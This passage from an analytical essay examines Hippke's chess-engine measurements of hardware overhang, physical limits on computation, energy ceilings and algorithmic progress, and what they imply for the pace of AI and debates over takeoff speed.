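When challenged, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" rather than just "thermodynamic limits". With that qualification, the two sides disagree less about physics than about what engineers will achieve. His estimate of one to two orders of magnitude is close to Epoch's and is a reasonable guess for today's kind of chip, but it doesn't hold for all possible computers.

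### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit does not apply to a computer that never erases anything. For example, a step that replaces *a* with *a* + *b* and keeps *b* loses no information, because subtracting *b* recovers *a*. A long calculation built from such steps accumulates intermediate results, and erasing them would use energy. A reversible computer instead copies out the answer and runs the calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state and, ideally, recovers most of the energy.

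To save this energy, the computer must also run backwards, which roughly doubles the number of steps, and it must store the intermediate results in the meantime. The hardware must also switch slowly, because abrupt changes waste energy. Many slow chips could make up for the lost speed, but only on work that can be done in parallel. Cannell expects such machines to be large and very sensitive to heat and stray radiation, and doubts that they would work well on Earth.

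In 2023, Cannell described the field of reversible computing as more or less one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) is more hopeful. It follows Frank, who gave up AI in the 1990s to study the most efficient possible computer, and suggests that reversible programs "may soon power AI" after decades of research, though this gain has not yet been measured. Hippke's assumption in *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* that reversible computing is impractical is therefore defensible for now, but his use of the Landauer limit as a ceiling depends entirely on it.

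### Bounds on speed and density

Physics also limits how fast a computer can work, however little heat it produces. According to the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with average energy *E* can pass through at most 4*E*/*h* fully distinguishable states per second, where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. Each joule allows about 6 × 10^33 states per second.

The physicist Seth Lloyd applied this in 2000 to one kilogram of matter. Its total energy is *mc*² = 9 × 10^16 joules, so

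4 × 9 × 10^16 / (6.63 × 10^−34) ≈ 5 × 10^50 operations per second.

A kilowatt of today's chips performs about 10^16 operations per second, more than 34 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of matter. But Lloyd's figure counts all the energy in the kilogram's mass. A solid computer can compute with almost none of that energy, because using it would mean turning the machine into radiation.

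Heat would also stop the machine long before it reached the speed bound. If each of those operations erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 1.6 × 10^30 watts, some 4,000 times the output of the Sun. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) overlooks heat when it uses the speed bound to estimate that a probe running on 1 watt could do the computing of billions of human brains. The bound depends on the energy a system contains, while a watt measures the energy it uses per second. At room temperature, 1 watt is enough for 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per second, thirteen orders of magnitude fewer than the bound allows for one joule.

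Storage density is just as far from its physical limit. Hippke and colleagues quote a maximum of 2 × 10^39 bits per gram, derived from black hole physics, compared with about 10^18 for the magnetic layer of a hard disk. For their interstellar probe, they designed a storage tape made of carbon chains that would hold roughly 10^23 bits per gram. This density is set by chemistry and is sixteen orders of magnitude below the maximum.

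Markov's *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* reviews limits from manufacturing, energy, physical space, design and verification effort, and algorithms. Several of these can also stop progress in chip design while the speed bound is still dozens of orders of magnitude away. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would take about 230 years to reach Lloyd's figure, so making his figure a billion times smaller would not change a forecast for the next few decades.

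## What Hippke's argument implies for the pace and ceiling of AI

Hippke's step from chess to AGI takes up only a few sentences of *Measuring hardware overhang*. Most of them are not results of the experiment, as this list of his claims shows:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computing than running it | A general observation about the networks of 2020, without figures |
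| A finished AGI could therefore run on many existing, slower machines, with a "risk of exponential speed-up" | Inference |
| Future algorithms will probably get 100 to 1,000 times more out of today's hardware | Analogy with the measured chess gap |
| The gain is limited: below a factor of 1,000 for chess on a very slow machine, with memory and waiting time capping other tasks | Guess |
| If AGI needs special chips or a lot of memory, old machines don't count until people build more of the right kind | Reasoning, plus one comparison of two chess engines |

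The first two claims concern a different overhang from the one Hippke measured. If an AI costs little to run, its owner can run many copies even if nobody improves the algorithm. *Taboo "compute overhang"* warns that people use the term in several senses and will misunderstand anyone who doesn't define it. Its preferred definition, a third one, is how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs.

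### A million copies

devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, put numbers on the cheap-running argument. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 70B on a cluster of about 24,000 graphics processors. With a finished model of that size, one such processor produces about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. If one copy of an AGI needs 40 tokens per second, the training cluster can run

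24,000 × 2,000 / 40 = 1.2 million copies.

devrandom cites Hippke's post but notes that it deals with "a slightly different dynamic". The million copies run on the new machines that trained the model, so the argument needs neither old computers nor better algorithms.

The gap between the computation needed to train a model and to run it grows with the amount of training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network), and running takes about two. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes as much computation as producing 3*D* tokens. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is equivalent to producing 45 trillion. One of devrandom's readers pointed out that developers usually train larger models on more data, which widens the gap.

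How many tasks an AI can complete with 45 trillion tokens depends on the task. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and agents call a model repeatedly. At 1,000 tokens per answer, 45 trillion tokens are enough for 45 billion answers. If an agent needs 10 million tokens for a long task, they are enough for 4.5 million tasks. Hippke's asymmetry still holds, but it shrinks by a factor of 10,000 when a developer makes an AI think 10,000 times longer.

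A million copies would also not work a million times as fast as one. Hippke made this point himself in *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, where he cited Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence, *N* workers can speed it up by at most

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

If *s*, the sequential share of the work, is 5%, even 1.2 million copies finish less than 20 times as fast as one copy. Faster chips avoid this limit because they also speed up the sequential part. devrandom mentions a chip that runs a single copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at 300 tokens per second.

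devrandom expects copies to cooperate better than people do, because anything one copy learns through further training can go to all the others. A reader objected that training a model for one task tends to make it worse at others, so a million specialists would not merge into one good generalist. Another replied that developers already combine updates from thousands of processors whenever they train a large model. That is a good reason to think copies could stay in step, but it doesn't show that they could divide up a hard problem well. A further reader noted that identical copies might share the same blind spots.

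The same reader asked why a million AGIs would matter in a world with eight billion people. devrandom answered that they could concentrate on AI research and improving themselves. The reader replied that if that were the most valuable work available, many people would already be doing it, and another million researchers might not change much. The chess experiments are relevant here because the copies' effect on the pace of AI depends on how much algorithms can still improve.

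Hippke's picture also requires available computers. A comment on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, describes how a single training run could create a capability nobody had before, after which anyone with the model's parameters could run many copies. They would still have to outbid the hardware's current users. The title of Newman's 2026 essay on the state of AI, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, suggests that spare capacity had become scarce by then.

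### How much better the algorithms can get

Hippke found a gap of two to three orders of magnitude between old and new chess programs and expected future programs to improve on today's by a similar factor. A reader of the 2020 post objected that his results set neither an upper bound nor a strong lower bound on the overhang. The results show that chess had an overhang when IBM built Deep Blue, but not that it has one now.

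The reader gave adding whole numbers as an example of a task without any overhang. Every input bit can change the sum, so a circuit needs at least one logic gate per bit, and the obvious method uses only a few. Chess programs might now be similarly close to the limit or very far from it, because nobody has proved that good chess needs much computing. Computer scientists call the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory PSPACE, and those it can solve in a modest amount of time P. They haven't ruled out that the two classes are the same. If they were, and if converting a low-memory method into a fast one added little overhead, a vacuum-tube computer might play perfect chess. Few experts expect that, but the reader is right that the gap between two existing programs doesn't show how far either is from the best possible one.

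Forethought estimated that distance for AI software at about 13 orders of magnitude. It put the computing a person does in a lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations and projected that training a then hypothetical GPT-6 would take 10^29. If an operation in a chip is as useful as one in a brain, the brain learns with five orders of magnitude less computing. Forethought then added 4 to 12 orders for possible improvements on the brain, since people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution had to work within biological constraints. The total is 9 to 17 orders, with a midpoint of 13.

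The two estimates can both be right, because they measure different things. Hippke measured how much less computing a program needs to play at a given level thanks to improvements programmers had found. Forethought estimated how much less computing developers might need to train a system if they had every improvement that anyone could ever find. A better training method doesn't necessarily reduce the computing needed to run the finished system. Forethought's estimate is also much less certain. Its range of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude alone covers a factor of 100 million, and Forethought describes the essay as a rough research note.

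Hippke raised an objection in another discussion that applies to this estimate. A reader of his post on the singularity had argued that a 20-year-old with an IQ of 200 has used only about 3 megawatt-hours of energy, so physics must allow someone to train such a mind with that much energy. Hippke answered that the person began with about 700 megabytes of genetic information, the product of millions of years of evolution, and that nobody knows how much of the training evolution had already done. The reader replied that writing 700 megabytes at 10^−21 joules per bit takes only about 6 picojoules. This is a good answer about what is physically possible, but a developer who doesn't have the 700 megabytes must search for something equivalent, and the resources this search takes affect how fast AI improves.

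An improvement may also help large computers more than small ones. Suppose that a system's error falls with computing *C* as

error = *A* · *C*^(−α).

Lowering *A* cuts the computing needed by the same factor at any scale, while raising α cuts it by a larger factor as the amount of computing grows. If α rises from 0.09 to 0.10, the new method needs only *C*^0.9 operations to match what the old one did with *C*. That is 10 times fewer when *C* is 10^10, and more than 300 times fewer when *C* is 10^25. One of Hippke's readers remarked that both the constants and the exponents of such curves have improved over time.

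The gap between old and new chess programs similarly shrinks on a machine as slow as a 386. Hippke commented that Stockfish's developers mostly test it in quick games, at a few million nodes per move, and that he thought nobody tuned it for far fewer nodes. Running new programs on old machines may therefore understate how much they gain on large ones.

### Is chess typical?

Hippke wanted to repeat the measurement for speech and image recognition. He doesn't seem to have done so, but there are figures from other sources for image recognition and production planning. A reader of *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* cited an OpenAI study which found that training for image recognition had become 44 times more efficient in seven years. *Computing Overhang*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, cites a 2010 report by scientific advisers to the US president on a production planning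 problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for 43,000.

| Task | Computing saved by better algorithms | Years | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chess, Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13 | 800× | about 25 | 0.12 |
| Image recognition (training) | 44× | 7 | 0.23 |
| Production planning | 43,000× | 15 | 0.31 |

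Chess is the slowest of the three. The gain in production planning is far larger than the factor of 1,000 that Hippke guessed as a maximum for chess on a slow machine. The comparison is rough, since one row is about training and the others are about running. The planning problem is also probably not typical, because people tend to cite it for its remarkable speed-up.

Exponentially growing computing power has produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, according to a summary of David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. Thorstad cites these diminishing returns as evidence against runaway growth in intelligence. A reader of Hippke's singularity post agreed that language models' test scores rise much more slowly than their size, but doubted that usefulness rises in step with test scores. A gorilla has 56% as many cortical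 neurons as a human (9.1 billion against 16.3 billion), but a human is much more than twice as useful economically.

The reader who compared chess with addition also gave a reason to generalise from chess. Humans evolved for neither chess nor engineering, so their brains may be equally inefficient at both, and computers should need about as much computing to match the best people at either. If so, Hippke's result would mean that a 486 could do the work of a top engineer. It seems more likely that chess suits computers unusually well, because a program knows the rules exactly and can check thousands of positions per second without error.

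### Leela and the need for special chips

Hippke cites Leela Chess Zero as evidence that neural networks run poorly on old machines. Leela needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo, though a Pentium 200, a chip from the 1990s, would still have been enough. He concluded that Leela scales down considerably worse than Stockfish, especially without a graphics processor.

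But a factor of two is small next to an overhang of two to three orders of magnitude, and 3,000 Elo is well above Kasparov's 2,850. By Hippke's figures, a neural network trained on modern computers and running on a 1990s home computer would have outplayed the world champion, if it fitted into the memory. He worried about the same situation with AGI. Hippke plotted Leela's strength against computing power, but the only point he gave in numbers is the Pentium 200 result, which comes from a simulation.

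He thought that the 4-gigabyte memory limit of 32-bit processors might rule out such machines. A reader replied that a large network could still run under this limit, only slowly. The computer can load one layer of the network at a time, and the chess networks of the time took up less than a gigabyte anyway. Hippke agreed. For a large language model, however, reloading every layer for every token could be too slow for practical use.

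Chess engines have since become less dependent on special hardware. Stockfish has used a small neural network since version 12, and Hippke ran version 13 on a laptop's ordinary processor. An AGI developed from today's language models would also run well on the graphics processors that companies have already bought for AI. His warning applies mainly to an AGI that needs a new type of chip, and to the many older computers that have no suitable chip.

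### An energy ceiling

Hippke also argued that energy would slow AI down in *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* (2020), which is almost certainly the article he referred to without a title in his comment about the Landauer limit. His post on the singularity links to it, as does a comment on *Predicting GPU performance*, the forecast he was apparently discussing. He put the energy for switching one transistor in a 2020 chip at 3 × 10^−18 joules, 1,175 times the Landauer limit. He expected chips to reach the limit in about 20 years, or in ten if wires and other losses use much of the energy. After that, he argued, AI could improve only through better algorithms, and progress would slow into an "AI winter" if researchers didn't find them fast enough.

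Hippke's gap is so much smaller than Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude because he compared one transistor switching with one bit erased and left out how many switches an operation takes. His prices do reflect that number. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, one euro (about a dollar) buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules, enough for about 10^28 erasures at the limit. He got only 10^22 operations from it, so he must have allowed about a million erasures per operation. In the same article he conceded that chip designers could reduce this number by accepting lower speed. The energy used per operation could therefore fall by much more than a factor of 1,000.

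Hippke may also have underestimated how much computation such a limit would allow. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 operations, and he thought computers at the Landauer limit could perform 1,000 times as many, enough for a GPT-4 and perhaps a GPT-5. But by his own figures, a billion dollars' worth of energy would power 10^31 operations, about 30 million times as many as GPT-3's training took. OpenAI has since trained GPT-4 and GPT-5 on conventional chips. Ho and Erdil, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that conventional chips could become efficient enough for training runs about 10 billion times larger than GPT-4's, if annual energy costs were the only constraint.

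People can also use more energy. A reader of Hippke's article estimated that the sunlight falling on the United States carries 10,000 to 100,000 times the power its computers consume. Forethought similarly allows five orders of magnitude for building more chips and powering them with energy captured on Earth. With six more for better chips and 13 for software, the total is 24 orders of magnitude.

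Several people still expect physical limits to matter soon. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, also bases his case on the physical reality of computation. *But won't we run out of data*, an online supplement to a book about the danger of superhuman AI, counters that people have wrongly predicted an imminent AI winter for a decade, while the field kept finding new designs. That record doesn't refute a forecast for 2040, and Hippke had already made an exception for new algorithms.

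In the later post on the singularity, Hippke put the probability of his assumptions about energy at 90% and that of the assumption that intelligence grows more slowly than computing at about 80%. If the two are independent, the probability that both hold is about 72%. He illustrated the result with a hypothetical AGI that scores 200 points on one kilowatt and needs ten times the power to gain a few more. One reader put the chance that Hippke's figure for the energy per operation is a fundamental limit below 1%. The reader has the better argument, because a million erasures per operation is a property of present circuits.

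Even if both assumptions hold, they imply only that growth stops somewhere. A reader asked why it should stop before a singularity instead of after one, and said they would call it a singularity if an AI improved itself for a week and stopped ten doublings beyond human intelligence. Hippke replied to another reader that nobody knows whether anything much more intelligent than humans can exist. He wrote that IQ might rise a thousandfold or level off at 210. Others answered that humans are unlikely to be near the maximum, because evolution selected for many traits besides intelligence, and that even a human-level AI would transform the world if it ran 1,000 times faster.

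Energy costs would hardly prevent human-level AI. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a computer that needed 1,000 times as much power would use $2 of electricity an hour at Hippke's price.

### Use in the takeoff debate

Christiano applied the chess results to takeoff speeds. His factor of 50 for the 1995 championship is the advantage one project would have had if it had received 20 years of software progress at once. That project could have beaten much richer competitors, but not ones with 1,000 times its hardware.

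Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a review of *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* that he had returned to the post several times to understand the evidence on takeoff speeds. He used it to estimate how fast algorithms improve independently of hardware. This is difficult to estimate from the historical record alone, because computing power and research effort have grown together. Hippke could vary the computing power while keeping the program fixed.

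Habryka asked for a follow-up in which the stronger program starts with fewer pieces, to see how much of a disadvantage greater intelligence or more computing can overcome. The answer depends heavily on the program. Leela Queen Odds, a version of Leela designed to play without its queen, does far better from that position than Stockfish, which was not designed for such games.
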